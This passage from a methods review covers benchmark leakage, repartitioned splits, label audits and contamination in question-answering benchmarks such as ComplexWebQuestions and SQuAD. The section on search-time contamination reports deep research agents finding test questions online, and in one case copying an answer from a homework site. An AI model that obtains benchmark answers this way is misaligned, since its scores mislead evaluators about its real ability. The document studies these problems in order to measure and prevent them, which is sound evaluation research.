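| Random subset | 90.3 | 71.9 | 91.6 | 71.8 |
| Typical items only | 88.4 | 50.5 | 88.3 | 31.3 |

The accuracies on all test items in the last row are averages over the three methods. The random subset is the same size as the set of typical items, about 80% of the original. On QQP, removing a random fifth of the training data lowered accuracy on the exceptions by 1.7 points, but removing the exceptions from training lowered it by 42.2 points. The loss therefore comes from which items were removed rather than how many. Putting back 20% of the missing exceptions recovered about half of the loss.

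QQP has only two labels, so 31.3% is well below chance. Within each cluster, the training items all have the majority label and the test items all have the other one, so a model that learned the clusters would do worse than chance. As with VQA-CP, the scores are therefore bad estimates of how a model would do on new questions.

Søgaard and colleagues argue that hard splits can estimate a model's score on new text better than random splits can. To build a hard test set, they pick a sentence at random and take the sentences most similar to it, so the test set is a cluster unlike the rest of the data. Across their seven tasks, the root-mean-square gap between the score on a split and the score on newly sampled text was about 17 points for random splits and 10 for hard ones. Most of that advantage comes from two tasks that test what a model's sentence representations contain. Without those two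 tasks, the gaps are nearly the same, at about 7.3 points for random splits and 6.6 for hard ones.

Their argument against relying on random splits doesn't depend on that average, though, because random splits can also rank systems wrongly. When they removed one layer from a system that labels parts of speech, its score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on new text. They recommend collecting several independent test sets or, if that is too expensive, using several hard splits.

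Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, reached the opposite conclusion after testing four models in 19 languages. The task was to divide words into meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". Scores on random splits were close to scores on new test words, while scores on hard splits were much too low. Random splits also ranked the models more consistently. But Liu and Dorr drew their new words from the same datasets, at random in the main comparison, whereas Søgaard and colleagues used text from other dates or publishers. A random split is bound to predict scores well on a random sample of the same data. Liu and Dorr had also removed repeated words beforehand, which eliminated the most obvious leak.

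The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A random split is fine for predicting scores on more data of the same kind, provided the items are independent, but it tends to overestimate scores once the data change. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, concludes that the purpose of an evaluation should determine the split. A random group split is better for repairing a benchmark with leaked siblings, because it removes the siblings without also making the test questions unusual.

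### Subtracting the control's change

Suppose a trained model scores $T_{\text{old}}$ on the old partition and $T_{\text{new}}$ on the new one, after training again from scratch. A control model scores $C_{\text{old}}$ and $C_{\text{new}}$. The estimated effect of leakage is

$$\hat{L} = (T_{\text{old}} - T_{\text{new}}) - (C_{\text{old}} - C_{\text{new}}).$$

Statisticians call this a *difference-in-differences*. For ComplexWebQuestions, it gives 17.3 points for SimpQA and 22.5 for SplitQA. All four scores contribute to the uncertainty of the result. Even if every seed in the new development set counted as only one question, the standard error for SimpQA would be about three points.

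The main assumption is that, without leakage, both models' scores would have changed by the same amount. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), which uses the method to measure what language models memorize, calls this *parallel trends*. The two models can start at different levels, since constant differences cancel, but harder questions must lower both scores by the same number of points, which is less likely if one model is much better than the other. Suppose a trained model scores 50% and a control 20%, and the new test questions are hard enough that every model loses a fifth of its correct answers. The trained model loses ten points and the control four, so the formula gives six points of leakage where there is none. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) warns of the same problem in tests of whether models can predict events, where too weak a control exaggerates the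 leak.

Two precautions are to use several controls with different scores and to repeat the calculation with percentage changes instead of points. Neither matters much for SimpQA because its control moved by only 0.1 points, which leaves almost nothing to subtract on any scale.

The control must also be free of the leak. That was easy to ensure in 2018, when models were trained only on the datasets their developers gave them. A current language model's pretraining data may include the benchmark. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) points out that newer models tend to be more capable and more exposed to published benchmarks, which makes it hard to find an unexposed model that is otherwise comparable.

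Finally, the formula assumes that the new partition affects the trained model only by removing leakage. This is the weakest assumption, because a new partition also changes what the model learns from. The control isn't trained on the benchmark, so its score can't show whether the new training set is less useful. If it is, $\hat{L}$ includes the resulting fall in score.

Some researchers apply the same formula within a single model, comparing questions that leaked with questions that did not. This also assumes that training on one question doesn't affect the score on another. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) calls this assumption strained. The criticism is fair, since models are supposed to learn things from one question that help with others. Comparing whole partitions avoids this particular problem.

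Testing the method on a leak of known size shows whether it can detect one. *CleanScore* (2026) describes experiments that deliberately leaked benchmark questions to a model by training on them. In one, the planned check required a difference-in-differences of at least +0.05 on the leaked wording, but the result was −0.220, so the study failed before anyone could use it to look for unknown leaks. In another, training made the model about nine points worse in general, but the paired differences barely changed on questions that had not leaked, because subtraction removed the general decline, as it should.

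### Other explanations for a fall

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The new test questions are harder | Test people and control models on both sets, or keep the test set fixed and change the training set |
| The training set is smaller or less relevant | Compare with a random split of equal size, and replace relatives with unrelated questions on the same topics |
| The mix of topics or question types has changed | Score each type separately and apply the old mix |
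| Chance | Repeat the group split and the training several times |

The best way to rule out harder test questions as the cause of a fall in score is to test two models on the same questions. Starting from a group split, the evaluator removes half of the questions from each seed in the test set and tests both models on the rest. The first model trains without the removed questions. The second trains with them in place of an equal number of unrelated questions, so the training set stays the same size. Any gain by the second model comes from having siblings of the test questions in training instead of other material, so no control model is needed.

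When building the new partition involves deleting items, the comparison needs a random split of the same size. In the peptide experiment, Lavertu and colleagues cut the random training set down to the size of the new one before comparing them, so smaller training sets can't explain the falls in score. The correlation between a small neural network's predictions and the true values fell from 0.664 under random splits to 0.505 under the new ones. The correlation for a simpler linear model fell from 0.599 to 0.516, so the network's lead disappeared.

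They also sorted the test items of one random split by similarity to the nearest training item. The network's correlation was 0.729 for the most similar items and 0.498 for the least similar, the latter close to its correlation under the new partition. This fits the leakage explanation, but peptides unlike any others may also be harder to predict, and there was no control model to distinguish between the two explanations.

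To check whether a changed mix of questions caused the fall, one can score each question type or topic separately and then weight the new scores by each category's share of the old test set, as in the calculations for Natural Questions. If most of the fall disappears, the changed mix was responsible for most of it. This method adjusts only for labelled categories.

Chance matters more with group splits than with random ones, because moving a group moves many questions at once. Over ten repetitions, the network's correlation had a standard deviation of 0.019 under random splits and 0.036 under the new ones. The partitions came out in the same order every time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the fall, but a single new split could easily have given a misleading estimate of its size. *Lo-Hi* supplies three splits per dataset and advises developers to choose settings on the first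 only, then average the scores over all three. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023), on detecting hate speech, describes a baseline of three random splits with three training runs, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the split from that of the training run.

### Leakage or a harder task?

Even if a fall remains after all these checks, people can disagree about whether it shows leakage. Siblings in training may help because the model remembers their answers, or because it learns something useful from them, such as which words in a web page indicate that someone was president. On one view, both are leakage, since the benchmark is meant to measure performance on questions from new seeds. On another, every model learns from examples like the ones it will later be given, and removing the closest ones only makes the task harder. The lower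 score would then be no more valid than the old one, and it could be less useful where people do repeat questions.

Experiments can test whether the model is recalling answers, though they can't settle the part of this dispute that is about what the benchmark is for. One test is to put siblings back into training with a wrong but plausible answer, chosen from the names in the test question's search results. A model that has learned only how to recognize presidents should still find the right one, while a model that relies on recall should often give the planted name. Ordinary mistakes can also provide evidence. In ComplexWebQuestions, a narrowed question rules out some of its seed's answers, so a model that repeats siblings' answers should give those excluded answers unusually often.

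Talmor and Berant ran neither test. Because they divided the seeds at random and their control score hardly changed, most of the 17-point fall is probably due to lost recall. Some of it may be due to the loss of useful practice, but their experiment can't show how much.

A study of SQuAD shows that scores can fall for reasons other than leakage. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues collected four new test sets instead of redividing the old questions, following the original procedure as closely as they could. One set used Wikipedia articles outside SQuAD's training and development sets, and the others used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. The researchers ran more than 100 existing models on the new questions without retraining them, and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

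They divide the difference between a model's old and new scores into three parts. The *adaptivity gap* arises when developers have tuned their models to the old test set through years of repeated use. The *distribution gap* is the effect of a different kind of text. The last part is sampling error in the new test set, about ±0.6 points for the new Wikipedia questions. These are some of the F1 scores:

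| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia questions | Amazon questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

On the new Wikipedia questions, the best model's score fell no more than human scores did, and the other models' scores fell less. There is no sign that developers had overfitted to the old test set, or that the original split by article had allowed much leakage from the training set to the test set. Repartitioning the old questions could not have tested for overfitting, because developers would already have seen them.

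The models lost an average of 17.4 points on the Amazon questions, 14.0 on Reddit and 3.8 on the New York Times, while people lost 3.0, 2.9 and 0.1. Miller and colleagues compared the test sets by type of answer, by how far the grammar of the question differed from that of the passage, and by the reasoning required. Adjusting for each of these explained little of the loss.

With people as the control, the formula gives XLNet an $\hat{L}$ of 10.4 points on the Amazon questions. That can't be leakage, because the same model, with the same training, did as well as people on new Wikipedia questions. The models had learned from Wikipedia passages and did worse on reviews. A new partition that shifts the topics can produce the same result, so the group split should be random and the topics should be compared afterwards.

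The table also shows that the choice of control can change the sign of the result. For BERT-Large on the Amazon questions, the formula gives +8.9 points with people as the control, but −9.1 with BiDAF, an older and weaker model. BiDAF's score falls more than BERT-Large's, so using it as the control hides the effect seen in the comparison with people.

### When the score does not fall

A steady score doesn't prove that the old partition was clean. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a study of brain-scan benchmarks, warns that people routinely misread a near-zero change after removing duplicates as evidence that a benchmark was sound. The score may hold despite the duplicates because the model is good enough to get them right without remembering them, or because it can't exploit them, like the original SplitQA. A steady score from a weaker or more forgetful model therefore doesn't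 guarantee that the next model's score will hold.

New data can also hide a problem if they contain the same shortcuts as the old data. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked ten models trained on SQuAD by how much they depended on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. They also ranked the models by their scores on five other question-answering benchmarks, which researchers often use to check whether a model has learned more than the quirks of its training data. If those checks worked, the two rankings should be similar.

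On TriviaQA, models with higher scores also tended to be better at avoiding the shortcuts, with a rank correlation above 0.8 (1 means the same order). The correlation was 0.09 for Natural Questions and 0.25 for SearchQA, which is built from search results, so good scores on these two were almost no guide to whether a model avoided the shortcuts. For SQuAD's own validation set, the correlation was higher, at 0.70. With ten models, small differences between these correlations mean little, but the gap between 0.09 and 0.70 is large.

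Part of the reason is that the benchmarks share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained a new model on each benchmark and measured its average relative loss of accuracy on questions where the shortcuts fail. The loss was 3.2% for models trained on either SQuAD or Natural Questions, but 15.3% for TriviaQA and 16.2% for SearchQA. So TriviaQA, the best of the five for exposing shortcuts in other models, was nearly the worst for training a model to avoid them. A benchmark's name and source are not enough to tell which use it suits, so anyone using a second dataset as a check should first run the shortcut tests on it.

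## What a new partition cannot repair: leftover overlap, wrong answers and pretraining data

### Seeds that paraphrase each other

Version 1.1 of ComplexWebQuestions keeps all the questions from one seed in the same set. But Talmor and Berant divided the seeds at random and mention no check for seeds that paraphrase one another. Many of them probably do, because the seeds come from WebQuestions, where Lewis and colleagues found a training-set paraphrase for 27.5% of test questions. Suppose the seed "Who was the president of Pakistan in 1980?" had a paraphrase among the other seeds, "Who led Pakistan in 1980?" (an invented example). If the paraphrase were in the training set and the original in the test set, every question generated from the paraphrase would leak the answer, just as questions from the same seed did in version 1.0.

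The 27.5% overlap should carry over fairly well to version 1.1, because a paraphrase of a test question has about the same chance of being in the training data. In WebQuestions that chance is 65%, since the training set has 3,778 of the 5,810 questions. In version 1.1, the paraphrase must be one of the 4,737 questions in WebQuestionsSP (82%) and then fall in the 80% assigned to training, which also gives 65%. So about a quarter of the test seeds probably have a paraphrase among the training seeds, or fewer if the program left many seeds unused. This is an inference, as nobody seems to have published a direct measurement.

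A rough calculation suggests that leftover overlap could matter to the score. In version 1.0, nearly every test question had siblings in training. If paraphrased seeds help as much as shared ones, about 27.5% of test questions still benefited in version 1.1, and SimpQA + NoDecomp's 17.2-point fall came from the other 72.5%. The gain per exposed question would then be $17.2/0.725 = 23.7$ points, and leftover overlap would account for $0.275 \times 23.7 = 6.5$ of the 30.6 points the system still scored. Without it, the score would be about 24, still above the 18.7 that the same reading model got on version 1.0 with no training on the benchmark.

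Checking for leftover overlap would be easy. Paraphrased seeds usually have the same SPARQL query, so a program could link seeds with identical queries and count the links between sets. Comparing words would catch fewer paraphrases, as Krishna and colleagues showed for ELI5.

An experiment in *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows how far copied queries can go on ComplexWebQuestions. For each test question, it finds the 20 most similar training questions and uses a vote over them to choose a chain of relations. A program then follows that chain through Freebase, starting from the entity named in the test question. This returned exactly the labelled answers for 22.3% of test questions and at least one labelled answer for 51.2%. Much of this success is legitimate, since a chain learned from a question about France can answer one about Pakistan. Repeating the experiment without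 the training questions whose seeds have the same query as the test question's seed would show how much of the success is not legitimate.

Gains from overlap like this are easy to mistake for progress. *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023) reports that training RoG on WebQuestionsSP as well as ComplexWebQuestions raised its ComplexWebQuestions score from 59.1 to 62.6, and describes a plan to generate more Freebase questions for further gains. Some of that gain probably came from the overlap between the two benchmarks.

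### An audit of the answers

Moving a question to another set does not correct its answer. For *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manually checked more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 KGQA benchmarks. Two annotators with experience in the field reviewed each pair independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They checked whether the answer was factually correct, whether the question was clear and, where the benchmark has SPARQL queries, whether the query was faithful to the question.

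Only 49.3% of 300 ComplexWebQuestions items and 52% of 100 WebQuestionsSP items were judged correct. The average across all the benchmarks was 57%. FreeBaseQA had the highest figure, 98.7%. Its trivia questions are so simple that GPT-4o answered 90.4% of them without a knowledge graph.

These are some of the faults they list:

| Fault | Benchmark | Question | Listed answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
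| Incorrect | WebQuestionsSP | Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis? | 2005 | A year, not a place |
| Outdated | WebQuestionsSP | Who is the president of Peru now? | Ollanta Humala | He left office in 2016 |
| Incomplete | GraphQuestions | The British coat of arms has which heraldic supporters included? | Lion | The unicorn is missing |
| Ambiguous | WebQuestionsSP | What was the book written by Charles Darwin? | 153 entries, 94 of them distinct | He wrote many books |
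| Ill-formed | ComplexWebQuestions | Which author wrote editions of "Notes from My Travels 's husband"? | Brad Pitt | There is no such book |

The last one looks like a composition that went wrong. Angelina Jolie wrote *Notes from My Travels*, so the seed question probably asked about her husband, and the worker who reworded the machine-generated version misunderstood it.

The percentages are approximate. With 300 items, the 95% confidence interval for ComplexWebQuestions runs from about 44% to 55%, and the interval for WebQuestionsSP is wider, so the audit doesn't show that one dataset is worse than the other. The annotators were also strict. They flagged "Who inspired the famous person who went to Willem II College?" because it doesn't say which famous person. But the listed answers, including Delacroix and Monet, are painters who influenced Vincent van Gogh, a former pupil, and a system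 with access to Freebase could work that out. If items like this count as incorrect, 49.3% understates the share of questions that are fair to a system that searches the graph.

Errors in the seeds spread to the questions built on them. A composition has the same answers as its seed, so one wrong answer in WebQuestionsSP can produce several in ComplexWebQuestions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that mistakes in GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, also reappear in benchmarks derived from it, sometimes in many generated variants.

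Wrong answers also complicate the comparison between versions 1.0 and 1.1. In version 1.0, a model could learn a seed's wrong answer from its siblings in the training set and get credit for repeating it. Version 1.1 removed that opportunity, so part of the 17-point drop may come from models no longer getting credit for wrong answers.

### Scores higher than the share of correct answers

The best systems now match the labels far more often than the audit suggests the labels are right. The table shows the percentage of ComplexWebQuestions test questions for which at least one of the system's answers is on the list, along with F1:

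| System | What it learned from the benchmark | Any listed answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterKGQA | The reference queries | 89.7 | 83.8 |
| ChatKBQA | The reference queries | 85.2 | 80.9 |
| Foresight-over-Graph, with GPT-4o | Which facts lead to the answer | 87.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, given 100 retrieved facts | Nothing itself, but its retriever trained on the benchmark | 56.5 | 51.1 |

The first two rows are from *RouterKGQA* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the third is from *Foresight-over-Graph* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and the last is from Jwa and colleagues. Papers often call the "any listed answer" measure Hits@1, although Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't require the system's top answer to be correct. Foresight-over-Graph's top answer was correct 80.2% of the time.

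If RouterKGQA matches 89.7% of the labels and only 49.3% of the items are sound, then at least 40.4% of the test set consists of faulty items whose labels it matches. Even if 55% of the items are sound, the top of the audit's margin of error, that minimum is still about 35%.

Lenient scoring explains little of this. RouterKGQA's F1 averages 83.8 over all questions. Questions without a match score zero, so the average over the rest is about 93. RouterKGQA usually returns nearly the whole labelled set and little else, presumably even when the auditors would call that set incomplete.

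A better explanation is that the system's answers and the labels both come from running queries on Freebase. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to turn questions into a simplified form of the reference queries, and a program runs the model's output on Freebase. The labels are the output of the reference queries, so a system that reproduces the query gets the listed answer whether or not it is true.

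A system can also learn the annotators' mistakes from its training data. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes rescoring existing systems after correcting a benchmark's reference queries. On two questions, the annotator had forgotten the keyword DISTINCT, which stops a count from including duplicates. A fine-tuned model, SFT CodeS-15B, had made the same mistake and got credit for it until the correction. Another system, CHESS, had lost credit on both questions under the faulty queries. Two questions are too few to establish how common this is, but they show that label errors can favour one system over another as well as add noise.

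A score near 90 is good evidence that a system can reconstruct the benchmark's queries, but much weaker evidence that 90% of its answers are true. To find out more, one could score trained and untrained systems on the items that Zhang and colleagues judged sound, and separately on those they judged faulty. If the trained systems' lead is much larger on the faulty items, they have probably learned the benchmark's errors.

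Jwa and colleagues report that GPT-5, with reasoning enabled and 100 retrieved facts per question, matched the complete list of answers for 51.2% of the test questions. The similarity to the audit's 49.3% is probably a coincidence. For 19.3% of questions, the portions of Freebase available for retrieval in their experiment contained none of the listed answers, so GPT-5 failed many questions for reasons unrelated to wrong labels.

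### KGQAGen-10k

Zhang and colleagues built a replacement from Wikidata, using a language model to write the questions and a database query to check the answers:

1. A program picks one of 16,000 entities from Wikipedia's list of vital articles and collects around 15 neighbouring entities and the facts that connect them.
2. GPT-4.1 judges whether these facts support a clear question that takes at least two steps to answer. If not, it names entities to explore, and the program adds facts about them.
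3. When there is enough material, GPT-4.1 writes a question, its answers, a SPARQL query and a list of the supporting facts.
4. The program runs the query on Wikidata. If the results differ from GPT-4.1's answers, a smaller model revises the query up to three times. If they still differ, the program discards the question.

This left 10,787 of 15,451 questions. The last step shows that the answers follow from the query, but GPT-4.1 could still have misread its own question when it wrote the query. A manual audit provides stronger evidence. Using the same protocol as before, the team found 289 of 300 items (96.3%) correct, although this time it was checking its own work.

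Current scores leave room for improvement. Under exact matching, GPT-4.1 answered 47.4% of questions correctly without a graph, and PoG, which searches the graph with GPT-4o, answered 50.7%. GPT-4o answered 82.5% when given the supporting facts directly. Accepting answers that a language model judged equivalent raised these figures to 57.0%, 60.2% and 84.9%, so exact matching makes the benchmark look harder than it is.

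In *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025) found that 9.4% of KGQAGen-10k's test questions contain their own answer, and they also criticized the dataset's random split. The split is less of a problem than in ComplexWebQuestions 1.0, because the program that generated KGQAGen-10k made about one question per starting entity instead of a batch. But questions that start from different entities, such as the Nobel Prize and Alfred Nobel, can still depend on the same facts.

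Cattaneo and colleagues' own dataset, GTSQA, has 32,099 questions, also written by a language model and checked against Wikidata. No test answer is the answer to a training question, 47.3% of the test questions have a query shape absent from training, and 37.2% need a relation absent from training. For the test set, they kept only questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly twice in a row when given the supporting facts. This filter removes broken questions and could also remove sound ones that are hard to reason about, but it rejected only eight of 1,630.

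### Test questions in pretraining text

A partition controls what a model learns only if its developers keep the test questions out of the training data. Developers of language models collect text from the web, where a code repository or dataset page may contain both the training and test questions of a benchmark. Both versions of ComplexWebQuestions contain the same questions, so a model trained on all of version 1.0 has also been trained on the test set of version 1.1. Withholding the test answers would not help much, because compositions have the same answers as their seeds, and those answers are public in WebQuestionsSP.

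Cattaneo and colleagues think recent models probably saw the older KGQA benchmarks in pretraining. Few developers publish their training text, so researchers mostly study open collections, and their results depend heavily on what they count as exposure. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) describes a search of a 100-billion-token sample of educational web pages for the longest stretch of text shared with each of 44,000 benchmark questions. Most questions had no significant overlap. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions with passages, had the most overlap, but many of the matches were in the passages, which don't necessarily reveal the answer.

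Spiesberger and colleagues searched for matching meaning instead of matching text and found duplicates of most CodeForces problems in Olmo 3's training data. The two results are compatible because a search for shared text misses most paraphrases, and programming problems may well circulate in more versions than factual questions do.

Exposure doesn't necessarily raise scores by much. On WebQuestionsSP, Jwa and colleagues gave seven open models sets of facts with one necessary fact removed. The models still gave the right answer at most 4.7% of the time, so memory contributed little under those conditions. But in Yuan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini without a graph gave at least one listed answer to 64.9% of the questions in WebQuestionsSP and 40.9% of those in ComplexWebQuestions. The models, prompts and scoring rules were different, which probably explains some of the contrast. Neither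 result shows whether a model remembers the benchmark itself, because it could have learned a fact such as who governed Pakistan from an encyclopedia.

Researchers also disagree about how inflated scores affect comparisons between models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) states one view in its title. If that is right, a contaminated benchmark can still rank models reasonably well while overstating what all of them can do. Its scores would still be a poor guide to how often a system will answer new questions correctly.

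### Answers found during the test

A system that searches the web can look up the test question, so it doesn't need to have memorized anything. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using six medical benchmarks and several *deep research agents*, which search and read web pages over many steps before answering. In one case, Tongyi Deep Research found the question on the homework-help site Chegg, abandoned its line of reasoning and gave the answer from the page.

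Search results can leak a benchmark in three ways. They can point to the benchmark, contain a question or its source, or contain both the question and its answer. A program detects the first kind from web addresses and the second from shared text, while a language model judges whether a page is the third kind. On one benchmark with human labels, the model found 83.3% of the leaked answers with no false positives.

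Tongyi found the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) in MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance-exam questions, but to only 34 of 1,273 (2.7%) in MedQA. Yet when Wang and colleagues sampled 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research visited a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of them. The leakage rate therefore depends on the agent as well as the benchmark, so a rate measured with one agent is weak evidence of the rate for another.

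One study concludes that search-time contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, a figure it gives for 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. This appears to be the difference between Tongyi's overall accuracy (24.8%) and its accuracy on the 77 questions with no sign of contamination (20.8%). The comparison assumes that the two groups are equally difficult. On MedMCQA, the same subtraction gives a negative inflation of about three points, because Tongyi did better on the clean questions (90.2%) than overall (87.3%). A likely reason is that agents search longer on hard questions and so come across more leaked pages.

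On MedMCQA, the leak added an estimated 1.8 to 6.1 points to Tongyi's score, depending on how well it would have done on the leaked questions without the leak. In the largest group of questions with leaked answers, it was right 97.5% of the time. Without web access, it scored 72.5% on the whole benchmark. If it would have done no better than that on the leaked questions, the leak added about $0.243 \times (97.5 - 72.5) = 6.1$ points. If ordinary searching would have brought it to 90.2%, as on the clean questions, the leak added only 1.8. Search raised the overall score by 14.9 points, so most of that gain seems genuine in either case. Blocking the leaked pages and running the agent again on the same questions would narrow the range.

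The web snippets distributed with ComplexWebQuestions date from 2018, so an agent restricted to them can't find later copies of the benchmark, as it might if it searched the live web.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still get through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Copying test questions and answers from the web | Patterns shared with the public questions | An organizer has to run the evaluations, and outsiders can't check the answers |
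| Questions newer than the model | Memorized questions | Facts the model already knew, and live search once the questions are public | New questions for every generation of models |
| Reworded questions | Recall triggered by exact wording | Recall of the underlying fact | Checking that each question still means the same |
| Old queries with new names | Memorized answers to the old questions | Familiar query structures | Running the queries again and checking the wording |
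| Fixed document collection | Finding leaked answers by live search | Anything learned in pretraining | Building a clean collection, and no test of live searching |

Private tests give the most direct protection against copying, but they are harder to audit. Zhang and colleagues could find the wrong answers in ComplexWebQuestions only because they could inspect its questions and answers. A private benchmark needs an independent auditor, or its errors may go unnoticed for years. Privacy also doesn't remove patterns in the data, since a text-only model outscored radiologists on ReXVQA's private chest X-ray questions.

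Language models have made new questions much cheaper to produce. The pipelines behind KGQAGen-10k and GTSQA can generate more questions, and rerunning the stored queries updates the answers when Wikidata changes. But both datasets are now public, so models trained since their release may have seen them. Regularly replacing the questions solves this problem but makes scores from different years harder to compare, because they are based on different questions. Organizers can make comparison easier by rerunning some older models on each new set.

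For search agents, Wang and colleagues recommend isolated environments and published logs of every query and page visited. Blocking known benchmark sites is simpler but misses copies on forums and exam-preparation sites. Logs let others find the affected questions and recalculate the score, though they don't prevent leakage. These checks require developers to reveal what their agents did. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on Tongyi partly because its searches and reasoning were fully visible.

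Rewording is the easiest remedy to apply to an existing benchmark and probably the weakest. "Who held Pakistan's presidency in 1980?" has the same answer as the original seed, so a model that has memorized the fact will answer correctly however the question is worded. Changing the names works better. Replacing Islamabad with Ankara in the complex question and its query produces a question with a different answer, which the graph supplies automatically. However, Freebase has been discontinued, so questions about the present would still get outdated answers, and any mistake in the original query would carry over to the new question.

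## Reporting results when a benchmark has several versions

Repairing a benchmark creates a new version, but people keep citing papers that report scores on the old one. Old and new scores don't belong in the same column because they measure different things. In a table headed "ComplexWebQuestions", SplitQA + NoDecomp's 55.0 from version 1.0 would rank far above SplitQA + Decomp's 35.6 from version 1.1, although SplitQA + Decomp scores higher when both are tested on version 1.1. Readers couldn't detect the problem from the table, since the two versions have the same name, questions and metric.

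### Which version recent papers used

Ten papers from 2026 that test systems on ComplexWebQuestions describe the dataset without giving a version number. Most probably used version 1.1, since version 1.0 was no longer available by 2022. But readers have to infer the version from the sizes of the sets, and those sizes are inconsistent.

Jwa and colleagues list the same set sizes as *TRACE*, with 3,531 test questions. *GraphWalker* (2026) and *Explore-on-Graph* (2026) also report 3,531. *Code-on-Graph* (2026) and *CoG* (2026) combine 3,531 test questions with 27,734 training questions, but on Hugging Face the training set of 27,734 comes with a test set of 3,475. Somebody probably copied the two numbers from different places. If the files themselves came from different partitions, about 80% of the test questions would appear word for word in the training set.

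*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 3,520 test questions, 11 fewer than the full test set, which can change a score by about 0.3 points at most. *Graph Visualizations in Prompts for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2026) uses a selection of 750. *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) cites only the paper that introduced version 1.0. *TRACE* swaps the citations for ComplexWebQuestions and WebQuestionsSP.

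The tenth paper, *OpCredit*, has a related problem with GrailQA. Li and colleagues tested their own agents on GrailQA's full development set and copied the scores of competing systems from earlier papers. According to *Code-on-Graph*, two of those competitors, ToG and PoG, had used a random sample of 1,000 questions. Using a random sample is less serious than using a different partition, because it favours no system, but it adds a standard error of about 1.4 points to a score near 75%.

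### What a report should state

- **Version.** The number and the paper that defines it. "CWQ" is not enough, since it can also mean Compositional Wikidata Questions.
- **Files.** Where they came from, how many questions each contains, and a checksum for each. A checksum is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing one character of the file changes it. Two teams can compare checksums in seconds to confirm that they have the same split.
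- **Training data.** Everything the system learned from, including related benchmarks such as WebQuestionsSP and any data used to train a separate retriever.
- **Metric.** The definition as well as the name. SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, has its own F1, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions the model gets right and the share of attempted questions it gets right. A model that attempts 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right has an accuracy of 60% but an F1 of 66.7.
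- **Removed items.** How many, why, and whether they count as wrong. In Jwa and colleagues' data, 683 ComplexWebQuestions test questions have no listed answer within the system's reach. A system that gets half of all the questions right, none of them among the 683, would score 62% in a paper that dropped them.

*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an evaluation network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. It allows different prompts if the aim is to find out the best each model can do. Evaluators who revise their procedure should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The makers of a new benchmark version could reasonably keep the same kind of record.

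### Replacing an old version

The people who replace a benchmark version can best prevent confusion. They should rerun existing systems on the new version, report old and new scores side by side, and include a control model to show whether the questions became harder. They should also mark the old scores as superseded but keep the old files available, so that other researchers can test a new system on the old version and compare it with systems that no longer run.

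In 2018, Talmor and Berant numbered the two versions of their benchmark, gave each its own results table and ran the controls on both. The main failure came later, when the files for version 1.0 disappeared.

Researchers rarely rerun old systems. *Knowledge Graph Question Answering Leaderboard* (Perevalov, Yan and colleagues, 2022) collected results from 100 papers on 98 systems, covering two editions of LC-QuAD and two of QALD, a series of multilingual challenges. Papers nearly always gave the same score for the same system, mainly because they had copied it from the original paper. The study found no evidence that researchers had tried to replicate results, and 72% of the papers left out competing systems that had been public for at least a year.

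The exceptions were versions of WDAqua-core, which others could test through a public demo. One paper copied an F1 of 38.7 on QALD-8 for WDAqua-core0, while another ran the system and got 33.0. QALD-8 has only 42 test questions, so two or three of them would account for the difference. Rerunning systems becomes harder with time. Of the 98 systems, 16 had an online demo or web service, and only eight of those still worked. If developers save their systems' answers, others can rescore those answers when a new version only corrects labels. After a repartition, the systems must be retrained, so others need the code.

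The 2025 re-release of LC-QuAD 2.0 handles the old data well but lacks the reruns. In *Q-NL Verifier*, Schwabe, Siebel and colleagues (2025) checked 300 of the original questions against their queries and found that only 60% expressed the query correctly. They had GPT-4o write a new question for each query in the dataset, and judged 97% of the new questions for the same 300 queries correct. The new dataset has its own name, LC-QuAD 2.0-synth, and each record keeps the original question beside the new one.

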